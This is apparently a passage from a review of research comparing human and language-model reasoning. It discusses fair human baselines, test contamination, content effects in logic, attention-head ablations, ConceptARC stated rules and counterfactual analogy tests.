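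The two papers also disagree about whether the original human average included two attention checks, such as asking whether a red door is red. Rakshit and colleagues say it did, and they attribute the gap between their 85 percent and the original 90 percent to those checks. Dentella and colleagues say they left the checks out. The checks could explain little of the gap in any case, because they made up 5 percent of trials, and adding that many perfect answers to a score of 85.2 percent raises it only to 85.9.

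The original team has continued to argue that models and people differ, using new tests rather than point-by-point replies. All five members contributed to *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025), which reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high accepted faulty sentences such as "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have." Linguists reject this sentence because it compares a number of athletes with one person, but ordinary readers often accept it. In Goldberg and colleagues' survey, people rated a nearly identical sentence 4.85 out of 7 on average for grammaticality. The model fell short of the linguists' standard, but its answer resembled that of ordinary readers.

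*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that shares two authors with the original, compared 313 people with 25 models in four languages and kept the text visible while people answered. In one item, Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. People tend to infer that Paul did not get the money, though this does not follow logically. The study found that models often missed such inferences or applied one reading to every case. The expected answer here goes beyond the literal meaning, whereas the kissing question required people to stick to it, so a model that always reads literally would do badly on this test but well on the earlier one.

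### Making the comparison fair

Firestone argues that a comparison should give people and machines similar constraints before anyone treats a difference in behaviour as a difference in ability. He discusses three ways to do this, mainly with examples from vision:

- Researchers can limit the machine as people are limited. An image classifier receives every pixel, while the human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a tiny change to an image may mislead the classifier and be invisible to a person.
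- They can limit people as the machine is limited. A classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that a strange image merely resembles a certain object. People who have to choose from the machine's labels often agree with it more than their free descriptions would suggest.
- They can give each side a version of the task that suits it, as the researchers did when they taught Nim sign language.

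By this standard, people should be able to reread the simple statements, as the models can.

A task can also make demands that have little to do with the ability it is meant to measure. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea, which comes from research on children, to language models. Hu and Frank tested models on analogies, trick reasoning problems, word prediction and grammar, using a more demanding and a less demanding version of each task. For example, asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical is more demanding than checking which one it assigns the higher probability. Models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A gap between a small and a large model, or between a small model and people, may therefore partly reflect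 the task's format.

The testing method can greatly change a model's score. Llama 2 averaged 66 percent in the original study of simple statements, but when Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong answers, the right answer had the higher probability on every question.

Scoring models by their probabilities is open to a reasonable objection. In an earlier dispute about grammar, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. People might also do better if researchers could read the probabilities behind their answers, but nobody can. Probabilities are good evidence of what a model has learned, but a user gets the model's written answer.

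A model may fail a test because it has misunderstood the instructions. In the n-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. An earlier study took GPT-3.5's poor scores on this task as a sign of limited working memory. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2025) tested a range of open models and found that weak ones failed at least partly because they did not understand the task or lost track of it.

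Researchers can also score machines against an inflated picture of human ability, a habit Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. They can avoid this by testing people on the same items as the machines. Dentella and colleagues did so for their questions, but not for the grammar examples that introduced those questions.

### Leaked tests and AI-assisted participants

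A model's training data may include a published test and its answers. Suppose the model has memorised 30 percent of the items and can solve 60 percent of the rest. It will score 72 percent and appear to beat people who score 70 percent. Memorising also distorts estimates of item difficulty, because the items that are easiest for the model may be the ones that appear most often online.

Dentella and colleagues put their questions online, so GPT-5 could have been trained on them before Rakshit and colleagues tested it in December 2025. The questions are simple enough that this probably made little difference. Rakshit and colleagues avoided the problem in their grammar test by writing new versions of the sentences. New items are the best check, but people have to be tested on them too, since a model's score may fall only because the new items are harder.

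A model can also train on a type of problem without seeing the test itself. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* treats this as legitimate but warns that it can make one family of models look better than another. It proposes giving all the models the same extra training before comparing them. It is harder to give people matching practice. A model trained on thousands of grid puzzles has had far more practice than someone who has completed one tutorial, so equal scores would not show that they learn new rules equally well.

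Human data can also be contaminated when online participants ask a chatbot for the answers. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on a Mechanical Turk summarising task had used a language model. That task was unusually easy to give to a model, and the share will differ for other tasks, but models have since become much better and more widely used.

If people score 70 percent on their own and a fifth of them paste every question into a model that is always right, the group's score rises to 76 percent. If the model makes mistakes, the group's answers will include those mistakes, and a study of error consistency will overestimate how similar people's errors are to models' errors. Attention checks don't detect this copying, because any current model can answer simple questions such as what colour a red door is.

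Supervising participants, as Ahn and colleagues did in their first experiment, helps guard against AI-generated answers. Tasks that are awkward to copy, such as drawing a grid by hand, also help, as do records of each action, which can show when a complete answer appears all at once. Software that claims to detect AI-written text is a weaker safeguard because it can also flag honest participants.

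### What a study should report

A reader can judge a human baseline only if the study describes the people and the test in enough detail. It should report:

- how many people took part, where and when the researchers recruited them, and their language, age, education and relevant expertise;
- what they earned, whether correct answers earned more, how many left early, and how the average changes under different assumptions about the missing answers;
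- the rules for excluding people, whether the researchers set them in advance, and the results with and without those people;
- the exact instructions, practice, feedback, time limit, number of attempts, format and tools, alongside what the model received;
- what the researchers did to prevent or detect AI use, and whether the participants or the model could have seen the items before.

The study should also publish each person's answer on every attempt at each item. LeGris and colleagues did this for ARC, so other researchers can choose the human standard that fits their question, such as one person's first try or the best that ten people can do.

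## Do people and models make the same reasoning mistakes?

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example: all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because things other than flowers may need water too. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form: all insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. Psychologists call it a content effect when people's answers change with the subject matter of a problem even though its logical form stays the same.

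### Belief and logic

If people and models share a content effect, the same change to a problem helps or hurts both. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested models including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 for this with three kinds of logic problem. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

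On the easiest problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were usually right and the content hardly mattered. Content had a clear effect on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People and models both tended to call a syllogism valid when its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed. Even among syllogisms of the same type, models were more likely to get one wrong if people did too.

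People and models behaved only partly alike on the Wason selection task, which shows four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver has to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a D has a 3 on the back". If the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. In Peter Wason's original experiment, people were much more likely to choose the 3 than the 7. The task is often easier with a familiar rule, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21". Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules helped both people and models, though the evidence was weak for two of the five models. But the large models did much better than people overall, and people made a different pattern of errors.

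Researchers have since found content effects in models on other logical rules, according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025). But the strongest recent models hardly show the effect on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and measured how much more accurate the models were when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 11 percentage points, reaching 47 among the weakest models but staying under 2 in the strongest.

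The largest gaps may have little to do with belief. Half of the problems used invented words such as "blargs", and the study counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, "invalid" was the right answer to 64 of the 82 problems in the first group but only 20 of the 78 in the second. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second, a gap of 52 points.

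One competition avoided this problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), by one of the competing teams, describes a set of 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. On a balanced set, a model that always answers "invalid" shows no gap. The organisers also divided each system's accuracy by a penalty that grows with its content effect, so a system that reasoned like a typical person would have scored badly.

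### Mistakes in everyday scenarios

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for content effects outside formal logic, using short scenarios like the one about the soup and the stove. They wrote 433 questions in 11 categories, such as whether an action moves an object, whether it changes an object's state, and where something is after a person turns around. Some questions ask for the outcome and others ask for a missing detail that would explain it, which makes 22 conditions. Every question has two answer options.

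Studdiford and Lupyan recruited 162 people online in January 2025 and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too fast. The remaining 142 answered 55 questions each, so each question received about 18 answers. They also tested 46 models. For 42 of them, they measured how strongly the model preferred one option to the other. For the other four, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, they recorded only whether the answer was right.

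Gemma-4-12b matched people's answers most closely, although it was less accurate than they were, and its preferences correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy across categories. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate but less humanlike, partly because they made too few mistakes to share many with people. Scoring these two models only as right or wrong also discards detail, which tends to lower correlations.

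The agreement across categories shows that people and gemma found the same kinds of question hard. Agreement on single questions was weaker and varied by category. For questions about actions that move an object, human accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the 42 models' preference for the right option, and 11 points higher when using gemma's preference alone. But the models' preferences barely predicted which questions people would miss about the compass directions of nearby objects, one of the hardest categories for people.

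In a second test, Studdiford and Lupyan took six scenarios and changed only the object. In a scenario where coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 percent of people said the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 percent said the stew gets colder. Gemma's answers varied even more from object to object than people's did. Across the test's 96 questions, Gemma's preferences correlated with human accuracy at 0.40.

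### Are the mistakes reliable?

Errors caused by lapses of attention would be weak evidence of how people reason, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested another group and later repeated the questions that each person had missed. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. The odds of a wrong answer were 3.84 times as high if the person had already got the question wrong. For example, if people had a 20 percent chance of missing a question they had first answered correctly, they would have a 49 percent chance of missing one they had first answered incorrectly.

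The errors were therefore not just random slips. But a person who repeats an answer may have read the question in the same unintended way twice, or may remember the first answer.

To check whether participants had copied answers from a chatbot, Studdiford and Lupyan correlated each person's answers with those of two models available at the time. A large group of copiers should form a second cluster with unusually high correlations, and they found no sign of one in a statistical test. The study's early date also makes copying less likely, because AI agents that could complete a survey by themselves were not yet common. Still, a few copiers, or people who used a chatbot for only some of the questions, might not form a visible cluster.

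In each of the 22 conditions, Studdiford and Lupyan also tested whether a participant's answers correlated better with the average of the other participants than with gemma's preferences. In 15 conditions, they found no significant difference and concluded that gemma predicted people as well as other people did.

The lack of a significant difference does not prove the two were equal. Each condition had about 20 questions, and each participant answered only two or three of them on average, so the test could have missed a real gap. To show equality, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap is negligible, then show that the data rule out a larger one. The average of about 17 other people is also noisier than the average of a whole population, so a model could match it and still fall short of the noise ceiling.

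### Switching off parts of the network

The behavioural results don't show why gemma makes humanlike errors, so Studdiford and Lupyan also intervened inside the network. They focused on attention heads, small components that pass information between the tokens of a text. Their method had four steps:

1. For each question, they wrote three versions that changed a detail that matters, such as north to south, and three that changed one that should not, such as a painting to a mountain.
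2. They took the output of one head from an altered version and inserted it while the model processed the original question.
3. They measured how far the model's preference moved. A head is content-sensitive if swapping the painting for the mountain has more effect than swapping north for south, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true.
4. They switched off groups of heads by setting their output to zero, then checked how well the model's preferences still correlated with human accuracy.

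Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly reduced gemma's correlation with people. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. On average, the correlation was about 0.20 lower without the content-sensitive heads than without the abstraction-sensitive ones. Across 15 models, the difference was 0.14.

The intervention shows that the match between gemma and people depends on parts of the network that respond to the painting or the mountain. Comparing answers could not have shown this, because the correlation could have had many causes.

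However, switching off content-sensitive heads may make models resemble people less simply because it does more general damage. Across the 15 models, it also reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads did, and a badly damaged model would resemble people less whatever had caused the resemblance. Content-sensitive heads also tend to lie in earlier layers, where damage carries through to all later ones, while the random heads came from the rest of the network. A stricter control would switch off random heads from the same layers, or compare interventions that reduce accuracy equally.

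Other work suggests that models also have mechanisms for processing logical form. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that language models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content but are entangled with knowledge about the world. Studdiford and Lupyan also found attention heads that respond to abstract relations. They claim that both models and people rely mostly on pattern matching in everyday problems, not that either lacks abstract knowledge.

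### Do both match patterns?

That conclusion depends on the answer key being right and on the details the researchers changed being irrelevant. Some of the answers are clearly wrong. In one question, Milwaukee is south of Mark, who then goes west. He should now be northwest of Milwaukee, but the options are northeast and southeast. In another, Mark faces south and turns 90 degrees to his right, while Ali faces east. Mark now faces west, but the answer in the key is that they face the same direction. In a third, a painting is on Ali's left and someone moves it to the left. The answer in the key is that it is now on Ali's right, so the 70 percent of people who disagreed were marked wrong.

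Errors in a benchmark's answer key make people and models look less accurate without necessarily making them look less alike. If both give the sensible answer and the key marks it wrong, the results wrongly count this as a shared mistake. Rescoring the answers with a corrected key would show how much these errors affect the comparison.

Other answers depend on how people read the story. When a story mentions a stew and then a stove, readers may assume that Ali means to heat the stew. The task asks for the most likely completion, so this is a reasonable guess, like assuming that a kiss was returned. People seldom heat a cup of coffee on a stove, which could explain why they answered that version differently. Likewise, vases break more easily than phones. Someone who understands the world well should consider such differences, so sensitivity to content is not always a sign of pattern matching.

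The evidence for a shared mechanism is also uneven. Researchers could switch off parts of a model, but they had only behavioural evidence from people. People could produce the same answers by imagining the scene and filling in what the story leaves out. Researchers also did not run these interventions on DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2, which avoided many of the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these two models also match patterns and have learned to apply better abstractions, but they say they could not inspect the models to find out.

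### Three other tasks

Three other studies used tasks that depend less on how people interpret an everyday story. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) asked for judgments about causes. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested how people and models collect evidence and draw conclusions from it. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) had models choose hints in a guessing game.

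| Study | People | Models | What the researchers compared the models with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dettki and colleagues | 48 students from an earlier study | More than 20 | Human estimates, with no single right answer |
| Guiomar and colleagues | 50, of whom 46 finished | A wide range, several at two levels of reasoning effort | Human play and a near-optimal strategy |
| Huynh | None yet | Seven small ones | Two ideal strategies and random choice |

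**Judging causes.** Dettki and colleagues used 11 questions about an effect with two possible causes, set in stories about weather, the economy and society. A simple example is wet grass, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, rain is very likely. If the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. This is called explaining away, and its strength is a difference between two probabilities:

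P(rain | wet grass, sprinkler off) − P(rain | wet grass, sprinkler on)

People's estimates gave a difference of only about 0.1, while most models gave a much larger one. Psychologists usually treat weak explaining away as a bias, but it could also reflect different assumptions about the problem. Suppose rain and the sprinkler are independent and each is 50 percent likely. If either always wets the grass and nothing else does, the probability that it rained, given wet grass, is 100 percent with the sprinkler off and 50 percent with it on, a difference of 0.5. If each wets the grass only half the time and other causes wet it 30 percent of the time, the probabilities become 68 and 56 percent. The difference is then 0.12, close to the human figure.

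When Dettki and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the estimates, people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes more than most language models did. The instructions didn't specify whether to ignore such causes, so the language models may have been following the stated rules more strictly rather than reasoning better.

When people had no information about the grass, learning about one cause changed their estimate of the other, even though the task described the causes as independent. This is harder to defend than the first pattern, because allowing for other causes of wet grass would not produce it. Only a minority of models made the same mistake.

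**Gathering and using evidence.** In the game that Guiomar and colleagues designed, one of four buttons flashes red 90 percent of the time and the other three flash red half the time. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in most rounds, and then names the different one. A red flash multiplies the odds that a button is the different one by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), while a green flash divides them by 5 (0.5 / 0.1).

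The design separates mistakes in interpreting evidence from mistakes in gathering it. Suppose a player names the right button in 60 percent of games, but the best conclusion from the same flashes would have been right in 65 percent. The player lost 5 percentage points by using the evidence badly. If a near-optimal player would be right in 72 percent, the player lost the other 7 points by pressing less informative buttons.

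People succeeded in about 61 percent of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best model. The best quarter of people did about 7 points better. The strongest reasoning models used evidence at least as well as people did, but skilled people were clearly better at choosing which buttons to press. Some of that gap may come from the format, because people used a screen that did not let them press unavailable buttons, while models typed their choices and sometimes wasted a round on an unavailable button.

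**Choosing a hint.** Huynh's task gives the model two lists of ten objects and a secret pair, one object from each list. The model must choose one of several fixed descriptions to help someone else find the pair. For a grapefruit and a tap, "the size of a football" is the closest description, but "the size of a chicken egg" rules out more of the other pairs. A good chooser could prioritise either closeness of fit or ruling out other pairs.

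Huynh scored seven models in three ways, giving 21 results. In all 21, the model's choices depended on which pair it had to describe, but in 8 of them its overall score was statistically indistinguishable from random choice. The test had only 125 questions, so those 8 results don't prove that the models were no better than chance, and models with more than 8 billion parameters might do better. Huynh has designed a version for people but has not yet run it, so the study doesn't show whether models agree with people.

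When someone gives the same wrong answer twice, the answer probably depends on something in the question. Retesting people can't show whether that is the feature the researchers had in mind.

### Does written reasoning make models more humanlike?

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, resembled people less than gemma did, but the two models also differ in size and training. A fairer test compares the same model with and without written reasoning, or at different levels of effort, as Dettki et al. and Guiomar et al. both did. Poddar et al. tried a prompt that told models to think step by step but reply with a single word, so it is a poor test of written reasoning.

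Correcting a model's errors can make its answers more or less like people's, depending on which errors it was making. In the ten-item test, Model B matches the typical person on four items and Model A on all ten. If written reasoning corrected every mistake, both models would match on seven, up from four for Model B and down from ten for Model A.

The button game resembles the case of Model B. Models that used little reasoning were poor at combining evidence, and people were fairly good at it, so better reasoning brought the models closer to people. In one game, gpt-oss-20b at low effort kept favouring an early candidate after the evidence had shifted to another button, but at high effort its estimates followed the evidence. Reasoning did much less to improve the models' choice of which button to press, so they became more like people only in combining evidence.

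In the causal task, written reasoning brought many models closer to people on one measure and further from them on another. It raised the correlation with human estimates, up to about 0.85, mainly for models that had matched people poorly when they answered directly. But it also strengthened explaining away in many models, where the effect was already stronger than in people. Both can happen because the correlation compares only how people and models rank the questions. Suppose people estimate the chance of rain at 60 percent with the sprinkler off and 50 percent with it on, while a model estimates 95 and 40 percent. Both rank the cases in the same order, but the model's difference is more than five times as large.

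People's answers also vary with how much they think. Lampinen and colleagues found that the participants who took longest on the Wason task were somewhat more accurate, mainly on the realistic rules. Reasoning at length may therefore shift a model's answers away from the average participant's and towards a careful participant's.

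## Can equal accuracy hide different ways of solving a problem?

Two solvers can give the same answer by following different rules. Researchers can check for this by asking each solver to state its rule, or by changing the problem in a way that should make no difference to someone who understands it.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Beger and colleagues took the first approach in their ConceptARC study, which they released in October 2025 and have since revised. ConceptARC dates from 2023 and covers 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. It has ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks. Beger and colleagues asked three models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) for the finished grid and the rule in words. The human answers came from the original study, in which online participants drew the grids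 and described their rules.

In one puzzle, each example starts with several coloured shapes, and the top and bottom ones then disappear. A participant and Claude both described the rule that way. Gemini, which received the colours as number codes, said the rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. This fits every example because the top and bottom shapes happen to come first in that order. But the codes are arbitrary, and Gemini's grid for the test was wrong. The rule from o3 was to remove all the smallest shapes, which does not fit the examples.

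Beger and colleagues would call the first rule intended, Gemini's unintended and o3's wrong. An unintended rule can also produce the right grid, as Claude's did in the puzzle about the middle colour. Even a wrong rule sometimes does. One puzzle had only two plausible answers, so a solver who didn't understand the principle would be right about half the time.

o3 produced the right grid on 77 percent of tasks with text input and no tools, while people, who saw pictures, did so on 73 percent. The models could also run Python code in the main analysis of rules, and the table shows the rules that accompanied correct grids in that setting.

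| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Missing or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27 percent of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. A score based only on grids would credit every correct grid equally, regardless of the rule given.

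The overall scores also hide large differences between concepts. On counting tasks, o3 scored 80 percent and people 61 percent, but on tasks where the solver cleans up a noisy picture, o3 scored 47 percent and people 89 percent. Beger and colleagues point out that a counting task often needs only a single row as its answer, while a clean-up task requires the solver to reproduce the rest of the grid.

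When the models received pictures, accuracy understated how well they understood the rules. With tools, o3 stated the intended rule on 40 percent of tasks but got only 29 percent of the grids right. For Gemini the figures were 24 and 6 percent, and for Claude 14 and 7 percent.

### How far to trust the stated rules

The comparison depends on raters judging whether a rule captures the intended idea. When four raters independently classified 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed on 85 percent of them on average, with a kappa of 0.70. Random disagreement would tend to shrink the measured difference between people and models. A bias shared by the raters would be more serious. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values, so raters could often have guessed whether a person or a model wrote a rule.

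The size of the gap between people and the models is uncertain because some of the human rules were missing or unclear. People's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule 7 percent of the time, or about 9 percent if the missing and unclear rules are left out. If all the missing and unclear rules were unintended or wrong, the share would be 26 percent, almost the same as for o3 and Gemini and higher than for Claude. That is unlikely, because it would mean that nobody who wrote an unclear rule had the right idea. There are also no human rules for incorrect grids, so the study can't show how often people's mistakes came from a reasonable but unintended rule.

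Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 tasks, using text without tools. Each model's overall rates stayed much the same, but the rule it gave fell into the same category in all three runs on only 54 to 56 percent of tasks. Any two runs agreed on 66 to 71 percent of tasks. Two raters reading the same rule agreed more often than that, so the models' rules did vary between runs. A rule from a single run therefore doesn't reveal a model's fixed strategy for a puzzle.

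People also solve the same problem in different ways, so there may be no single human method for a model to match. Ahn and colleagues recorded every change their participants made while drawing answers to ARC puzzles. On harder puzzles, people's sets of changes had less in common. Yet several people often submitted the same wrong grid, even when some had gone straight to it and others had partly started again.

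The input format limits which shortcuts a solver can use, since someone who sees colours cannot sort them by code number. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they received numbers, though nobody had tested this. They reply that others had cited high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

The results with pictures suggest that the input format is only part of the explanation. About 30 percent of the correct grids o3 produced from pictures still came with an unintended or wrong rule. But o3 could use Python to turn the pictures back into numbers, so its task doesn't fully match the one people did.

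A model could reach its answer one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid a model produced matched the rule it stated, and 92 to 98 percent did when the tasks were given as text. This is weak evidence for correct grids, because the intended rule and several others would all match, but wrong grids are more informative. In the text setting with tools, o3 produced 117 wrong grids, 61 of them with an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Only about nine of all its grids failed to match their stated rule, so at least about 52 of those 61 did match. The stated rule was therefore closely tied to the answer, though the model could still have produced both by some other process.

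### Tests of newer models

The three models in the ConceptARC study date from 2025, and their successors score much higher on these puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether newer models could use a rule in several ways. They gave five models 400 ARC puzzles and, in separate conversations, asked them to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
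- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a faulty pair;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

Claude Opus 4.6 got 88 percent of grids right on the standard task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89 percent. But Claude passed all five of the other tests on only 38 percent of puzzles, compared with 58 percent for Gemini. Kimi K2.5 got only 63 percent of the standard grids right, yet it passed all five as often as Claude did.

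Some of the drop is expected because passing all five tests is harder than passing one. GPT-5.4 passed each test on 74 to 85 percent of puzzles. It passed all five on 47 percent, compared with the 34 percent expected if its failures on different tests were independent.

Much of the rest may be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed every test. At least one failure appeared in 25.5 percent of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2 percent with the same test given five times. Varying the test exposed more failures, but repetition alone would have revealed most of them.

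The paper also reports that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. Its main evidence is that when the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21 percent of the time. But a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer. How often a model failed despite writing a correct program is more informative. GPT-5.4 failed to make up a valid new pair in 18 percent of the cases where its program was correct. However, it worked out the rule afresh in each conversation, so it may have inferred a different rule rather than misapplied the one it had written. The researchers expect a person who has grasped a rule to pass all five tests, but they did not measure whether people do.

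Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts in ConceptARC. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87 percent on the original puzzles and 63 percent on the new ones, while Gemma-4-31B fell from 79 to 58 percent. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them. Some of the new puzzles may also be harder. Qwen's accuracy on counting fell from 91 to 33 percent, and the new counting puzzles show the count as stripes over the original grid instead of as a separate bar. The researchers judged the new set to be no harder overall, but testing people on it would provide better evidence.

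Each new puzzle has ten test grids, so it is easier to see whether a model has found a rule that works every time. Qwen solved at least one grid on 93 percent of puzzles and all ten on 23 percent. A model can miss a grid because its rule is only partly right or because it makes a mistake while writing out the cells. A solver that uses the right rule but has a 10 percent chance of such a mistake on each grid would get all ten right 35 percent of the time.

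### Changing the letters but not the problem

Letter-string analogies are another way to look for different methods. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it appeared to have developed the ability to reason by analogy.

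GPT-3 could also have done well because the ordinary alphabet is common in its training data. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the alphabet. Suppose e and m swap places, and the solver can see the new order. If a b c d changes to a b c m, then i j k l should change to i j k e. The relation is the same as before, but a solver who falls back on the usual alphabet will answer i j k m. Other versions moved up to 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols.

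Lewis and Mitchell tested 263 people online, along with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet became less familiar. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75 percent, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent.

The contrast was weaker on harder problems, such as those where the second string was also longer or in reverse order. With one such complication, people scored 36 percent and GPT-4 27 percent, and people also did much worse with symbols than with letters. With three complications, people scored 26 percent and GPT-4 20 percent. Unfamiliar alphabets made little further difference to either, but this result reveals little because scores on the original problems were already so low.

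### Was counting the obstacle?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered problems also test counting. To see how two letters in a scrambled alphabet are related, a solver has to find their positions, and language models of that time were bad at counting. A model might therefore fail even if it could reason by analogy.

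One test used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions and got 70 of 120 problems right, which was not significantly different from people's accuracy. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. One type of problem required the model to notice that a sequence skipped a letter. GPT-4 solved one of ten such problems, the only one where it used code to check the gap.

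This supports the counting explanation, but some of the improvement may have come from written reasoning. The version of GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning, while the researchers told the version without code to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. Many of the simplest problems require only that step, though models may do it less reliably as part of a larger problem.

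Webb and colleagues also looked at the mistakes. For example, x k l y w might change to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. A solver who applies the swap to a new string may get an answer that the researchers mark as wrong. Reasonable alternative rules like this accounted for 46 percent of GPT-4's errors when it used code and 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. The two groups solved different problems, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they show that people also find unintended rules. The ConceptARC data could not show this for incorrect grids.

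The results of another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests are harder to explain by counting. They used three-by-three grids of digits with one entry missing, normally in the bottom right corner, and moved the gap elsewhere. People scored 72 percent on the originals and 77 percent on the altered version. GPT-4 fell from 81 to 48 percent, even though it correctly located the gap in all nine simple checks. Someone who compared only the original scores would have concluded that GPT-4 was the better solver. Moving the gap may still have added a difficulty of its own, because a language model writes text in order and a gap at the end is easiest for it to fill. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed the scores of either people or GPT-4.

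Results from other models of that period were mixed. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one analogy task but GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. Newer models are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

Changing the symbols in a puzzle can still affect a newer reasoning model's accuracy. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ARC puzzles with the usual digits and then with symbols such as ! and ? in their place. Over two runs, its accuracy averaged 79 percent with digits and 65 percent with symbols. Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC had made the model too dependent on the digits. The model may also have had more trouble reading the symbols, since a row of punctuation can be split into tokens differently from a row of digits. Asking it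 to copy a grid or name the symbol in a certain cell would help separate these explanations.

### What each method can reveal

The rule a model states can reveal a shortcut that its answers do not. In one ConceptARC puzzle, overlapping shapes form a stack and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude's rule was to choose the colour that fills the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Because the bottom shape is partly hidden, this rule would give the right answer on all of the puzzle's test grids, and more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the shortcut.

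Researchers can alter a problem to check whether the solver depends on such a rule. For example, they could place a thin cross on top of a solid square. The square is at the bottom, but the cross fills less of the rectangle around it, so Claude would pick the cross if it followed its rule. Choosing the cross would be good evidence that Claude was using the rule it had stated. If it chose the square, it might have used a better rule than the one it described, or worked out a new one for this attempt.

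Without a stated rule, a failure on an altered problem shows that the change mattered, but not whether the solver relied on a shortcut, misread the new format or lacked a separate skill such as counting. Human participants also need to take the altered version, in case the change makes the problem harder for everyone.

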